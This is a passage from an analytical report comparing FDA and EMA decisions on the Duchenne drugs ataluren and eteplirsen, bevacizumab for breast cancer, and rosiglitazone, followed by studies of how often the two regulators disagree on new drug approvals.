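| Trial | Boys in the main comparison | Length | Gain over placebo in the walk test | p-value |
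|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 2b, low dose | 114 | 48 weeks | 29.7 m | 0.149 |
| Phase 3 | 228 | 48 weeks | 13.0 m | 0.213 |
| Study 041, boys in decline | 185 | 72 weeks | 8.3 m | 0.36 |

Study 041's p-value implies a standard error of about 9 metres, so the true effect in these boys was probably between 9 metres of harm and 26 metres of benefit. We can be fairly confident that it was smaller than both the 30 metres PTC's investigators first hoped for and the 43 metres in the middle group of the phase 3 trial. A broader scale of movement abilities, the North Star Ambulatory Assessment, also showed no significant difference (p = 0.126).

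Another study undermined the theory of how the drug works. In 2018 the FDA rejected a further appeal but suggested that PTC might win accelerated approval if it could show that ataluren raised dystrophin levels, according to PTC Therapeutics (2018). PTC later measured dystrophin in 20 boys before and after 40 weeks of treatment. The median fell from 0.42 percent of the normal level to 0.33 percent.

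In September 2023 the CHMP recommended against renewing ataluren's authorisation. It confirmed that opinion in January 2024, and normally the Commission would then have ended the authorisation. Instead, in May 2024 the Commission asked the committee whether the data were complete enough to judge, and whether new evidence from ordinary practice might change its opinion. The Court of Justice of the European Union had meanwhile ruled in a case about another medicine, Hopveus, whose maker complained that the EMA's outside experts had conflicts of interest. After that ruling the EMA convened a new expert group for ataluren and restarted the assessment from that stage.

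The CHMP then considered three recent publications (EMA, 2024). One described a patient registry and another surveyed 12 clinicians, so neither had new evidence that the drug worked. The third pooled the three trials, but the committee said that this analysis had several methodological shortcomings and could not overrule the negative results of the individual trials.

That reply is a little hasty, since all three trials leaned in ataluren's favour and pooling can reveal an effect that each trial was too small to confirm. Roughly pooling the phase 2b trial's reworked result with the other two gives a gain of about 13 metres and a p-value near 0.03, but this leaves out the double-dose patients, who gained nothing. Including them lowers the gain to about 11 metres and raises the p-value to about 0.07. Ataluren may have a small effect, but the evidence for even that depends on whether the double-dose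 patients are counted.

PTC also compared boys in two registries. Those in the first had taken ataluren for an average of 5.5 years between 2015 and 2022, while doctors had followed those in the second between 2006 and 2016 without ataluren treatment. The treated boys seemed to keep walking for longer, but the CHMP thought the two groups differed too much for a firm conclusion. Care for Duchenne may well have improved between the two periods, which alone could make the later group look better.

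The CHMP voted against renewal again in June 2024 and, after PTC requested another re-examination, in October. PTC's chief executive, Matthew Klein, objected that the CHMP kept relying on the boys chosen for Study 041's main analysis and ignored the totality of the evidence. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PTC Therapeutics’ Translarna misses European regulatory hurdle again* (2024), Klein also said the FDA was more open to reviewing all the evidence. But the CHMP had asked for a trial of those boys because they seemed most likely to benefit, so discounting their results afterwards would have been odd.

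The Commission ended the authorisation on 28 March 2025 but, according to PTC Therapeutics (2025), indicated that individual countries could use exceptions in EU medicines law to let patients continue treatment. Britain, which has left the EU, decides separately, as the charity Action Duchenne explained to families.

The FDA was no easier to persuade. After Study 041, it told PTC that the trial was not substantial evidence of effectiveness, according to Meglio's *CHMP Issues Negative Opinion for Renewal of Conditionally Approved Therapy Ataluren* (2024). It accepted a new application in late 2024, but according to pharmaphorum's *PTC pulls file for Duchenne therapy on FDA feedback*, PTC withdrew this too in February 2026, after the agency said it was unlikely to approve the drug. The next month Senator Ron Johnson said he was "enraged" by the FDA's stance. By then PTC expected its remaining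 supply for American patients to last about six months, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *PTC Therapeutics Shares Updated Community Letter Regarding Ataluren* (2026).

### Eteplirsen: one official against the reviewers

Eteplirsen's path was almost the reverse. Sarepta's 12-boy study was too small to show reliably whether the drug affected walking, so the argument for approval relied on a surrogate endpoint, dystrophin in muscle samples. Treated boys had some dystrophin, but less than 1 percent of the normal amount. The boys in PTC's dystrophin study already had a median of 0.42 percent before they took any ataluren, although the two studies' measurements are not directly comparable.

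In April 2016 FDA staff sent the outside advisers a briefing that was highly critical of how Sarepta had run its eteplirsen study, according to RAPS (2016). At the advisers' meeting, where families pleaded for the drug, Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neurology division at the time and later backed aducanumab, said that anecdotes and emotion did not change the data. The advisers voted against eteplirsen.

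Janet Woodcock, who headed the FDA's drug centre, decided to approve it anyway because she thought the increase in dystrophin was reasonably likely to predict a benefit, as accelerated approval requires. Some biological support for this view comes from Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease in which muscles make shortened or scarce dystrophin and patients generally keep walking for much longer. But nobody had shown that a dystrophin level below 1 percent would help.

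Ellis Unger, the senior official directly above Dunn's division, formally appealed the decision on 18 July. According to RAPS, his appeal listed the groups within the FDA that thought Sarepta had not shown the drug to be effective at the dose studied, including the neurologists, statisticians and clinical pharmacologists. Those three groups would disagree with one another over aducanumab four years later. The appeal went to the commissioner, Robert Califf, through the acting chief scientist, Luciana Borio, whose memo is in the FDA's published file as Borio (2016), in *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*.

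Commissioner Califf deferred to Woodcock. When his draft decision circulated, Borio objected that it played down the "miniscule" amount of dystrophin, and Unger disputed Califf's view that the approval would set no precedent, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*. Pink Sheet's *Woodcock's Consideration of Sarepta Financial Issues Raises Eyebrows* reported that Woodcock had told the internal appeals board that work on Duchenne drugs could suffer if eteplirsen failed, and had discussed Sarepta's financial health. A company's finances are not evidence that its drug works, and the statutory test does not mention them.

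The FDA announced the approval on 19 September 2016. In a statement that Fortune (2016) quoted, Woodcock stressed how hard it is to develop drugs for so few patients and said the agency eagerly awaited the confirmatory trial that Sarepta had to run.

The CHMP refused eteplirsen on 31 May 2018, the same day it widened ataluren's approval to younger boys. In a letter, it asked Sarepta for data showing that very low amounts of shortened dystrophin brought patients lasting benefits, according to Muscular Dystrophy News' *CHMP Opposes Approval of Exondys 51 to Treat DMD in Europe*. Sarepta argued that the drug slowed the loss of breathing function and asked for a panel of neuromuscular specialists. The committee re-examined the application and confirmed its refusal on 20 September, according to the EMA's *Refusal of the marketing authorisation for Exondys (eteplirsen)* (2018).

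### Why each agency chose the drug it did

Sheridan (2018), in *EMA expands Translarna DMD label while nixing Exondys application*, wrote of a "curious gap in understanding" between the two agencies on Duchenne. Some of the gap comes from their early-approval rules. The FDA's accelerated approval can rest on a predicted benefit, but the EMA's conditional authorisation can't. Eteplirsen had a measured change in dystrophin and little else, which suited the FDA's rules, and the FDA approved it. Ataluren had unconvincing results on walking and no good evidence that it raised dystrophin. That kind of evidence suited the EMA's rules better, and the EMA approved it.

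The FDA's 2018 advice to PTC fits this explanation, since the agency asked for the same kind of evidence it had accepted from Sarepta. PTC had argued before the 2017 meeting that ataluren deserved the flexibility the FDA had shown eteplirsen.

But the rules did not force either approval. Nearly all the FDA officials who reviewed eteplirsen applied the same accelerated-approval test as Woodcock and thought the drug failed it. The CHMP refused ataluren in January 2014 and accepted it in May, under the same law and on the same trial. With a different centre director at the FDA, or without the re-examination at the EMA, the two agencies might have refused both drugs. These two cases therefore do not show how strict either agency is in general. Both agencies had doubts about both drugs, and each approved one despite those doubts, by a different route.

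### Confirmation that came late or not at all

Sarepta was slow to begin the confirmatory trial required for eteplirsen. Three years after that drug's approval, the company sought accelerated approval for golodirsen, a similar drug for boys whose mutations can be treated by skipping exon 53. The FDA at first rejected it. In the rejection letter, Unger asked why Sarepta had not begun the eteplirsen trial when some 469 patients had already received the drug commercially. According to RAPS, he also wrote that the agency knew no more than in 2016 about whether small amounts of shortened dystrophin helped patients.

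Sarepta appealed and won. According to Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*, Peter Stein, a more senior official, approved golodirsen in 2019 on the same surrogate and criticised the delay. In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Sarepta's third drug of the type, casimersen, for boys whose mutations can be treated by skipping exon 45. The approvals of all three drugs depended on the unproven idea that a small amount of shortened dystrophin helps patients.

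The ESSENCE trial eventually tested that idea for golodirsen and casimersen, comparing the drugs with placebo over 96 weeks in 225 boys aged 6 to 13. The primary endpoint was how fast a boy could climb four steps. Sarepta had switched to it from the six-minute walk test about a year before the results, according to Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs*. In November 2025 the company announced that the difference was not statistically significant, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Sarepta Announces Completion of ESSENCE Trial* (2025). Sarepta said the findings were still consistent with evidence from ordinary practice that added dystrophin slows muscle weakness.

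ESSENCE did not include eteplirsen, so it can't show whether that drug works. But its result weakens the reasoning behind the 2016 approval, because the three drugs share a mechanism and a surrogate endpoint. As with ataluren, a small benefit could still exist, since ESSENCE's 225 boys are too few to detect one reliably in a disease that progresses so unevenly.

The latest split concerns Elevidys, a one-time gene therapy that also makes muscles produce a shortened dystrophin. The FDA first approved it in 2023, again by the accelerated route, and Sarepta sells it in the United States. The EMA recommended refusal on 24 July 2025. *CHMP rejects Elevidys in latest setback for Sarepta* (Beaney, 2025) attributes the refusal to the main trial, EMBARK, which had shown no effect on movement abilities after 12 months. Sarepta accepted the verdict, but its partner Roche, which had made the European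 application, said it would keep working with the EMA. In January 2026 Sarepta Therapeutics (2026) presented three-year results in which treated boys declined more slowly than matched boys from outside the trial. Matching makes this comparison better than an unadjusted one, but it has the same basic weakness as ataluren's registries, because the boys were not randomly assigned to treatment. Public Citizen counted five Duchenne drugs that the FDA had approved on shortened dystrophin, four of them Sarepta's, and found that none had shown a convincing benefit over placebo.

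### Why the approvals were hard to end

Ataluren's authorisation had to be renewed every year, which should have made it easier to end than an American approval. That advantage largely disappeared because the authorisation stayed valid while the CHMP, PTC and the Commission disputed the renewal, and the drug remained on sale for 18 months after the committee first voted against it. Each earlier renewal was easy to justify because the new trial was unfinished. The CHMP had made the trial a condition for keeping the drug, but waiting for the results became a reason to keep it. When the trial's due date slipped by a year, the drug stayed on sale for another year.

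The United States had no annual renewal, so no deadline forced officials to reconsider eteplirsen. Unger raised the missing trial in a letter about a different drug. The FDA could have moved to withdraw the approval over the delay, but never did. Congress's 2022 reform addresses this problem, but it came six years too late for eteplirsen.

Both agencies also faced companies whose finances depended on the drugs, and families with nothing else to try. The CHMP heard from parents of boys with Duchenne at every stage of the ataluren review and acknowledged each time how badly they needed a treatment. Unlike a refusal, a withdrawal takes away a drug that a boy may have taken for most of his life, and his parents may believe he is still walking because of it. They could be right about their son, and the average result of a trial can't show whether they are.

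Early approval arguably helps fund the trial that tests whether a drug works. PTC earned revenue from ataluren and completed a 360-patient trial, which was good enough to persuade the CHMP to stop supporting the drug. Sarepta also earned revenue from eteplirsen, but more than three years later it had not started the trial it owed. The difference probably has less to do with the companies than with the yearly renewal, when PTC had to satisfy the CHMP about its obligations. Sarepta faced no yearly renewal at the FDA.

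Golodirsen and casimersen failed ESSENCE, the trial meant to support their full approval. The FDA still agreed to let Sarepta submit the ESSENCE results with other data, and by August 2026 it had accepted applications to convert the two drugs' accelerated approvals to full approval (Sarepta Therapeutics, 2026). The applications do not cover eteplirsen. If the FDA refuses, golodirsen and casimersen could leave the market, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta Plans FDA Run for Duchenne Exon Skippers Despite Confirmatory Trial Failure*.

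## Bevacizumab and rosiglitazone: splits over drugs already in use

Twice in late 2010, the FDA and the EMA announced different verdicts on the same day about a drug that doctors had prescribed for years. On 23 September, the EMA's drug committee (CHMP) recommended suspending the diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia) throughout the EU, while the FDA left it on the market under tight restrictions. On 16 December, the FDA proposed withdrawing its approval of bevacizumab (Avastin) for breast cancer, while the CHMP supported keeping it for use with one chemotherapy drug.

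The agencies had nearly the same evidence in both cases. For bevacizumab, they had three large trials in women starting chemotherapy. The EMA used a longer follow-up of one of them, and the FDA also counted a fourth trial, in women who had already had chemotherapy. For rosiglitazone, both had the same pooled analyses, large trial of heart risk and study of American patients. The CHMP also used the FDA's analyses, published that July.

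### Three trials of bevacizumab

Bevacizumab is an antibody that blocks VEGF, a protein that tumours use to grow blood vessels. Genentech, the Swiss firm Roche's American subsidiary, first sold it for bowel cancer. It later tested the drug with chemotherapy in women with metastatic breast cancer, which has spread and is essentially incurable. Their tumours did not make large amounts of HER2, a protein that other drugs can target.

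The first trial, E2100, gave 722 women the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel and gave about half of them bevacizumab as well. Its primary endpoint was progression-free survival, the time until a patient's tumours grow or she dies. The median was 5.8 months on paclitaxel alone and 11.3 months with bevacizumab, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report for AVASTIN* (2011). But median overall survival was 26.5 months with bevacizumab and 24.8 without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

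The European Commission fully approved the combination in March 2007 (Leo, Hentschel and colleagues, 2020, *FDA and EMA Approvals of New Breast Cancer Drugs*). That December, the FDA's advisers voted 5 to 4 against it, partly because nobody had shown that women lived longer or felt better. The FDA approved it anyway in February 2008, but only through accelerated approval, using progression-free survival as the surrogate endpoint. Genentech had to confirm the benefit in two trials already under way, AVADO and RIBBON1.

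The table gives the FDA's figures from *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication* (2010) by Richard Pazdur, who ran the agency's cancer drugs office. A hazard ratio of 0.48 means that, at any given time, women on bevacizumab were progressing or dying at about half the rate of the others. Docetaxel and paclitaxel are both taxanes, a family of drugs.

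| Trial | Chemotherapy | Women enrolled | Gain in median progression-free survival | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2100 | Paclitaxel | 722 | 5.5 months | 0.48 |
| AVADO | Docetaxel | 736 | 0.9 months | 0.62 |
| RIBBON1, first part | A taxane or an anthracycline | 622 | 1.2 months | 0.64 |
| RIBBON1, second part | Capecitabine | 615 | 2.9 months | 0.69 |

Bevacizumab delayed tumour growth by a statistically significant amount in all four comparisons, but women did not live significantly longer in any of them. The EMA reported a longer delay for AVADO than the FDA did, 1.9 months, because it used a later analysis, when 439 women in the main comparison had progressed or died, rather than 304. The hazard ratio in that analysis was 0.77, which is weaker than the FDA's.

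### Why the FDA ended the use

The FDA had made the approval depend on the two later trials showing either a similar delay in tumour growth or longer survival, and they showed neither. Pazdur suspected that E2100's result was a "random high". Its investigators had stopped the trial early, after 357 of the planned 546 events, and a trial that stops while its results look good tends to overstate the effect.

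Genentech argued that bevacizumab worked especially well with paclitaxel, and that neither later trial had used ordinary paclitaxel. Pazdur answered that the company had proposed those trials as confirmation, expecting the drug to work equally well with any chemotherapy. He found no clinical or laboratory evidence of a special interaction between bevacizumab and paclitaxel.

Bevacizumab could also cause severe high blood pressure, bleeding, and holes in the stomach or bowel. Pazdur put deaths from the drug at 0.8 to 1.2 percent of patients in the breast cancer trials. Many patients and families had told the FDA that bevacizumab worked for them. The agency replied that, because women took it with chemotherapy, nobody could tell from one woman's experience which drug had helped.

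In July 2010 the FDA's advisers voted 12 to 1 to remove the use. The agency sent Genentech formal notice on 16 December, and the company asked for a hearing. According to the Federal Register notice of the hearing (2011), the FDA "may" by law withdraw an accelerated approval when a later trial fails to confirm the benefit, so Genentech argued that the agency could keep the approval while the company ran another trial. After a two-day hearing in June 2011, the advisers rejected this argument and voted 6 to 0 for withdrawal.

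Margaret Hamburg, then the FDA's commissioner, revoked bevacizumab's breast cancer approval on 18 November 2011, two years after Genentech had submitted the later trials' results. It was the first time the agency had completed such a hearing and withdrawn an accelerated approval, according to *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval* (Karst, 2011). Hamburg chose withdrawal over a narrower label because Genentech had not identified a group of women whose benefits outweighed the risks, according to Pink Sheet's *Avastin Loses Its Breast Cancer Claim*. She also declined to say how large a delay in tumour growth would have been enough, according to Pink Sheet's *Avastin Decision Leaves Lingering Uncertainty*.

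### Why the EMA kept one combination

The CHMP had already supported a full approval, so it asked whether new data had changed the balance of benefits and risks. It also saw progression-free survival as a benefit in itself, because delaying cancer growth can also delay symptoms and further chemotherapy. The committee argued that longer survival is harder to demonstrate because patients go on to other treatments. In AVADO and RIBBON1, even women who had been on placebo could later receive bevacizumab, which may have hidden a survival gain.

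The committee judged each combination separately because it did not consider paclitaxel and docetaxel interchangeable. It kept the paclitaxel combination because of the E2100 trial. It dropped the docetaxel combination, which it had accepted only in 2009, because the gain was small and new RIBBON1 data raised doubts about survival. Among the 181 women in RIBBON1 who took docetaxel, the death rate was 45 percent higher with bevacizumab than with placebo, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

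The CHMP's outside experts had agreed about paclitaxel but thought the case for docetaxel was unchanged, because the survival result was probably due to chance. The committee used RIBBON1 unevenly, treating a non-significant result in 181 women as a reason to drop docetaxel and one in 124 women as support for paclitaxel. Those 124 had taken a different formulation of paclitaxel, and the experts thought the result had limited relevance.

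Luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference between E2100 and AVADO. In simple analyses by blinded assessors, the hazard ratios were 0.54 in E2100 and 0.77 in AVADO. If the drug worked equally well in both trials, a gap at least that large would arise about one time in 70, though this slightly overstates the evidence against luck because of early stopping. The difference in taxane may not be the reason either, because the trials also differed in other ways. E2100 ran mostly in the United States, several years earlier, and its patients knew which treatment they were getting.

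Most of the gap comes from the groups that did not get bevacizumab. Median progression-free survival was 5.8 months on paclitaxel alone and 8.2 months on docetaxel alone, compared with 11.3 and 10.1 months when bevacizumab was added. Docetaxel may be the stronger drug, as the EMA suggested, which would leave bevacizumab less to add. If so, a woman who could have had docetaxel alone gained about three months from the combination that Europe kept, not five and a half. The EMA also cited three other trials in which women on paclitaxel and bevacizumab went more than 11 months without progression. Those trials support E2100's result for the combination, but not the size of its gain over paclitaxel alone, for which the agency gave no figures.

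The CHMP's choice was defensible if delaying tumour growth is worth severe side effects, which it may be for some women. In E2100, half of the women on bevacizumab had at least one of the listed severe side effects, compared with a quarter of those on paclitaxel alone. But the FDA had promised to keep the approval only if later trials confirmed the benefit, and keeping it without that confirmation would have undermined accelerated approval.

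On 16 December the CHMP also refused a combination with capecitabine, but it reversed itself on 14 April 2011 after Roche asked for a re-examination, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Positive opinion on a change to the marketing authorisation for Avastin (bevacizumab)* (2011). The label limits this combination to women for whom other chemotherapy, including taxanes, is not suitable. Leo and colleagues found that the European breast cancer approval was still in place in 2020.

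### The evidence on rosiglitazone and the heart

Rosiglitazone, made by the British company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), lowers blood sugar by making the body more sensitive to insulin. It went on sale in the United States in 1999 and in the EU in 2000. Because the drug could cause fluid retention and heart failure, the CHMP allowed it only as a second-line treatment and barred it for people with heart failure. The CHMP also required a long-term trial of the drug's effects on the heart and circulation, which became RECORD.

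Before that trial had finished, the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski combined 42 smaller trials in a meta-analysis. They found about 40 percent more heart attacks among patients on rosiglitazone than among those on placebo or other diabetes drugs. The absolute risk was small. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report for AVAGLIM* (2010), on a combination pill that contains rosiglitazone, describes GSK's own analysis of 42 trials with 14,237 patients. In that analysis, 1.99 percent of patients on rosiglitazone had a shortage of blood to the heart, compared with 1.51 percent of the others, or about one extra case for every 200 patients.

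Pooling the trials could not fix their weaknesses. Most were short, and they were not designed to measure heart attacks. The RECORD trial was meant to fill that gap. Investigators added either rosiglitazone or another standard drug to patients' existing treatment, and the two groups had almost identical rates of cardiovascular death or hospital admission (hazard ratio 0.99, 95 percent confidence interval 0.85 to 1.16).

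For heart attacks alone, the hazard ratio was 1.14, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.63. That range includes a fifth fewer heart attacks, no effect, and a larger increase than the one in the meta-analysis. RECORD's results were reassuring about cardiovascular risk overall but could not rule out the increase in heart attacks found in the meta-analysis. Patients and doctors also knew who was taking rosiglitazone, and this could have influenced which events they reported.

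In March 2010 the CHMP still thought rosiglitazone's benefits outweighed its risks and supported a five-year renewal. Two new studies came out on 28 June. Nissen and Wolski's updated meta-analysis of 56 trials found 28 to 39 percent more heart attacks among patients taking rosiglitazone, as Praities reported. David Graham and colleagues compared rosiglitazone with pioglitazone, the only similar drug on the market, in 227,571 older Americans on Medicare. Those taking rosiglitazone had more strokes, heart failure and deaths.

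The meta-analysis found more heart attacks but no significant rise in cardiovascular deaths, while Graham's Medicare study found more deaths but no significant rise in heart attacks. Graham's study was not randomised, but the CHMP considered it robust. The committee's outside experts concluded in July that the evidence against rosiglitazone had grown stronger and that the drug had no unique advantage over pioglitazone.

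### Restricted in one market, suspended in the other

The FDA's advisers voted in July 2010 to keep rosiglitazone on sale with added warnings. On 23 September the agency limited it to patients who could not control their diabetes with other medicines, according to The Pharma Letter's *Double whammy for GlaxoSmithKline, as European regulator suspends Avandia* (2010). American patients could then get the drug only under a special risk-management programme.

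The CHMP had already restricted rosiglitazone in 2008, when it barred the drug for people with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, and added a warning for others. The EMA then examined British primary-care records and estimated that about 8 percent of patients on the drug had a heart condition for which the label prohibited it. The committee concluded that no further measure would reduce the risk (European Medicines Agency, 2010). The suspension would last until GSK could identify a group of patients for whom the benefits outweighed the risks.

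Three months later the same committee trusted doctors to follow a narrow label for bevacizumab. The two decisions were not necessarily inconsistent. The bevacizumab label is easy to follow because the cancer specialist who prescribes the drug also chooses the chemotherapy, whereas a family doctor prescribing rosiglitazone has to know about heart disease that may be years old or undiagnosed. The FDA's restriction on rosiglitazone relied less on doctors' memory, because patients had to go through a programme to get the drug.

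The availability of pioglitazone, a good alternative, strengthened the case for suspending rosiglitazone on doubtful evidence of harm. Even if there was only a one-in-four chance that the extra heart trouble in GSK's analysis was real and that pioglitazone did not share it, moving 1,000 patients to pioglitazone would prevent about one case on average, and in the experts' view the patients would lose nothing. Alternatives also mattered for drugs such as AMX0035, where the lack of them was a reason to accept doubtful evidence of benefit.

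But the best argument for the FDA's exception was that a good alternative on average may not suit everyone. Some patients could not take pioglitazone or had not done well on it, and others had been stable on rosiglitazone for years. Pioglitazone, the alternative, also came under suspicion when the CHMP later sought further analysis of a possible link to bladder cancer, according to Pink Sheet's *EU Suspends Avandia; Pressure On Open Decision-Making May Stay*.

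The regulators also had different legal options. In Europe, the Commission can ask the CHMP whether to maintain, change, suspend or withdraw any authorisation of this kind. It asked about rosiglitazone in early July and issued a binding decision on 3 December. In the United States, rosiglitazone had an ordinary approval, so the FDA could not use the quicker procedure it used against bevacizumab. That may have made restricting the drug more attractive.

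Ending the breast cancer use of bevacizumab was a milder step than suspending rosiglitazone, because bevacizumab stayed on sale for other cancers. American doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer, but insurers were less likely to pay, as PBS reported. The use remained legal in England, but BioCentury's *Avastin bevacizumab regulatory update* (2010) reports that days before the CHMP's verdict, NICE advised against funding bevacizumab with a taxane because it thought the benefit limited and uncertain.

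### What happened to rosiglitazone afterwards

Researchers at Duke University later re-adjudicated RECORD, using the patients' records to reclassify the deaths, heart attacks and strokes without knowing who had taken which drug. Their results were much the same as the original results. In November 2013 the FDA announced that it would lift most of its restrictions, and it ended the remaining safety programme in December 2015.

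The re-adjudication answered the complaint that RECORD's investigators might have reported events unevenly. But the trial was no larger, so the uncertainty about heart attacks remained wide. A better test, TIDE, was already under way in 2010. It was due to enrol 16,000 patients and compare rosiglitazone directly with pioglitazone, with results expected in 2015 or 2016, but it never finished.

The question did not come up again in Europe, where GSK did not apply to renew rosiglitazone's suspended authorisation and it expired on 11 July 2015. By then American doctors could prescribe the drug with few restrictions. The FDA's restrictions had been easier to reverse because the drug was still on the US market when the new analysis appeared. A European reversal would have required GSK to invest in a drug it could no longer sell there.

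### Opposite verdicts on the same day

The FDA and EMA both announced their bevacizumab decisions on 16 December 2010. That date appears on the FDA's notice to Genentech, on its public explanation, *Questions and Answers about Avastin* (2010), and on the Italian medicines agency's copy of the EMA's press release, *L'Agenzia Europea dei Medicinali completa la valutazione di Avastin* (2010). For rosiglitazone, GSK confirmed that both agencies had announced their decisions on the same day.

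The agencies probably timed their announcements deliberately, since the announcements are unlikely to have coincided twice within three months by chance. The CHMP adopts its opinions at monthly meetings that other regulators know about in advance, and Pazdur signed his memo on bevacizumab the day before the announcements. Announcing together kept either verdict from looking like a reaction to the other and spared doctors weeks of wondering whether the second agency would follow the first.

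The agencies announced their decisions on bevacizumab on the same date, but neither mentioned the other's in its public statement. The FDA told women that the drug's risks outweighed its benefits in metastatic breast cancer, but the EMA told them that its benefits outweighed its risks if they took it with paclitaxel, the only bevacizumab combination the FDA had approved for the disease. Neither agency explained that the CHMP counted a delay in tumour growth as a benefit in itself, while the FDA wanted evidence that women lived longer or felt better, or a much larger delay than the later trials had found.

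## How often the agencies disagree, and why

The drugs in the previous sections are well known because the FDA and the EMA disagreed about them, so they can't show how often the agencies disagree. A joint study by officials from the two agencies compared their decisions from 2014 to 2016 on 107 applications for new medicines. According to Paquet's summary of the study on the legal site JD Supra, the agencies' first decisions matched in 91 percent of cases, and their decisions matched in 98 percent after companies had resubmitted applications or asked for re-examinations.

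*EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the FDA at first turned down eight products that the EMA approved, and that the reverse happened only once. This is surprising after the Alzheimer's and ALS cases, in which the FDA approved drugs that the CHMP refused. The one product that only the FDA approved at first was ixazomib, a pill for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, which it had approved in four months. BioWorld's *Amgen myeloma drug Kyprolis to benefit from surprise EMA rebuff* (2016) described the CHMP's negative opinion as one of the agency's most baffling in recent years, and the EMA later approved the drug. The agencies never resolved their disagreement over ataluren and corifollitropin alfa, a fertility drug, both of which the EMA had approved and the FDA had not.

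Much of the gap between 91 and 98 percent comes from procedure rather than judgement. The FDA approved most of its second-attempt drugs on the same extra data that the EMA had received during its first review. European reviewers can stop the clock and wait for such data, whereas the FDA may send a complete response letter. The study counts that letter as an initial disagreement even if both sets of reviewers asked for the same thing.

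When the agencies disagreed, including on the type of approval and which patients could receive the drug, the most common reason was that they drew different conclusions about efficacy. The second most common, according to the EMA, was that they had different clinical data. Some other differences concerned manufacturing or data integrity.

With only two lasting splits in three years, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 percent of applications. Splits look more frequent in the years just after the study. The CHMP refused eteplirsen in 2018, too late for the study to count it, and glutamine, a treatment for sickle cell disease, in 2019. The FDA had approved glutamine because patients in its trial made fewer hospital visits for pain crises on average, but the CHMP thought the drug's main study had not shown this.

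The EMA's CHMP rejected abaloparatide, an osteoporosis drug sold in the US, partly because it had to exclude unreliable data from two trial sites, RAPS reported in *EMA's CHMP Rejects Two Drugs Approved by US FDA*. *New drug submissions in Canada* (Lexchin, 2023) cites research that found five European refusals of drugs the FDA had approved between 2017 and 2020.

### Drugs that only one agency approved

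Disagreement appears far more common in longer lists of approvals. Lau and Seifert counted 347 new drugs that both agencies approved between 2013 and 2023, 185 that only the FDA approved and 42 that only the EMA did. About 40 percent of the drugs therefore had approval from only one agency.

The agencies did not disagree about most of these 227 drugs. Some reached European patients through national authorisations, which the count leaves out. Of the 185 FDA-only drugs, 43 date from 2023, the last year of the study, and the EMA may have approved some of them afterwards. Nine of the 42 EMA-only drugs were for COVID-19. The EMA gave such products conditional authorisations, which count as approvals, while the FDA mostly used emergency authorisations, which don't.

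Lau and Seifert also list nine drugs that one agency approved and the other rejected after a review, but not all of these were disagreements about the evidence. The agencies did disagree about roxadustat, a drug for anaemia in chronic kidney disease. The EMA approved it in 2021 with a plan for managing the risk of blood clots, while the FDA wanted another trial because of the same risk. The FDA rejected bulevirtide, a drug for hepatitis D, over manufacturing and delivery, and asked for no new data on whether it was safe or worked.

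Kühler, Bujar and colleagues (2019), in *To what degree are review outcomes aligned for new active substances*, looked at why some drugs had approval from only one agency. Of 115 new drugs approved in 2014 to 2016, 24 had only FDA approval and nine had only EMA approval at the end of 2017. The most common reasons were that the company had not applied to the other agency or that a decision was still pending. They concluded that rejection was never the reason. That fits the general picture, but it can't be quite right if the nine included ataluren, which the FDA rejected in October 2017.

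The clearest evidence comes from drugs for rare diseases, known as orphan drugs, for which the US and the EU both offer companies special incentives. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* (Ding, Hopkins and Martin, 2026) followed 814 FDA approvals from 2011 to 2023. The EMA had not authorised 271 of them for the same use by the end of 2023. The table shows what happened to all 814 in Europe, counting each use of a drug separately.

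| Outcome in Europe | US orphan approvals |
|---|---|
| Authorised by the end of 2023 | 543 |
| Authorised later, by September 2025 | 30 |
| Authorised, then withdrawn or suspended | 19 |
| Company withdrew its application during the review | 11 |
| Refused | 9 |
| No explanation on record | 202 |

Ding and colleagues infer that companies never applied for most of the last group. If so, the EMA considered about 612 of the American approvals, and 20 of those applications, or 3 percent, were refused or withdrawn. That is close to the joint study's rate of lasting disagreements, although the two studies cover different drugs and only Ding and colleagues count withdrawals separately.

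### Disagreements that leave no refusal

The 3 percent figure is probably too low, since some companies may not apply to the EMA because they expect a refusal. Ding and colleagues favour a commercial explanation, in which small firms can't afford to negotiate prices country by country for a handful of patients. Their data are consistent with this, as the odds of EMA authorisation were about 70 percent lower for products from small companies than for those from large ones. But small companies may also have weaker evidence, and because the study examined each factor separately, its results can't distinguish between the two explanations. If one in ten of the 202 companies' decisions not to apply reflected an expected refusal, the total number of disagreements, hidden and open, would double from 20 to 40.

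The study also left out the few products whose American approval had since ended. Their omission matters because a stricter agency would be most likely to refuse drugs that the FDA approves on thin evidence and that later fail, as AMX0035 did.

Withdrawals also hide disagreement, as Biogen's did for aducanumab. Mitsubishi Tanabe withdrew its European application for the ALS drug edaravone in 2019, after the CHMP raised questions about it. The FDA had approved the drug in 2017.

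Counting only formal rejections can miss most of a regulator's negative verdicts. Health Canada posts the outcome of every application for a new drug, and Lexchin found that it formally rejected only two of the 272 new drugs it considered between December 2015 and the end of 2022. Companies withdrew 14 applications, 11 of them after Health Canada had found problems that would have prevented approval, so there were effectively 13 negative verdicts.

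The FDA had approved seven of the 15 drugs that failed in Canada, four of them on similar information. Health Canada and the EMA considered the same information on five of the drugs and reached different outcomes on two. Lexchin suggests that "regulatory culture" may explain some of the differences, and that may be right. But the sample includes only drugs that failed in Canada, so it can't show how often regulators disagree. Lexchin also had trouble comparing Canadian and American decisions because the FDA did not then publish its rejections. The rejection letters it now releases should make such studies easier.

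### Agreement about promising drugs

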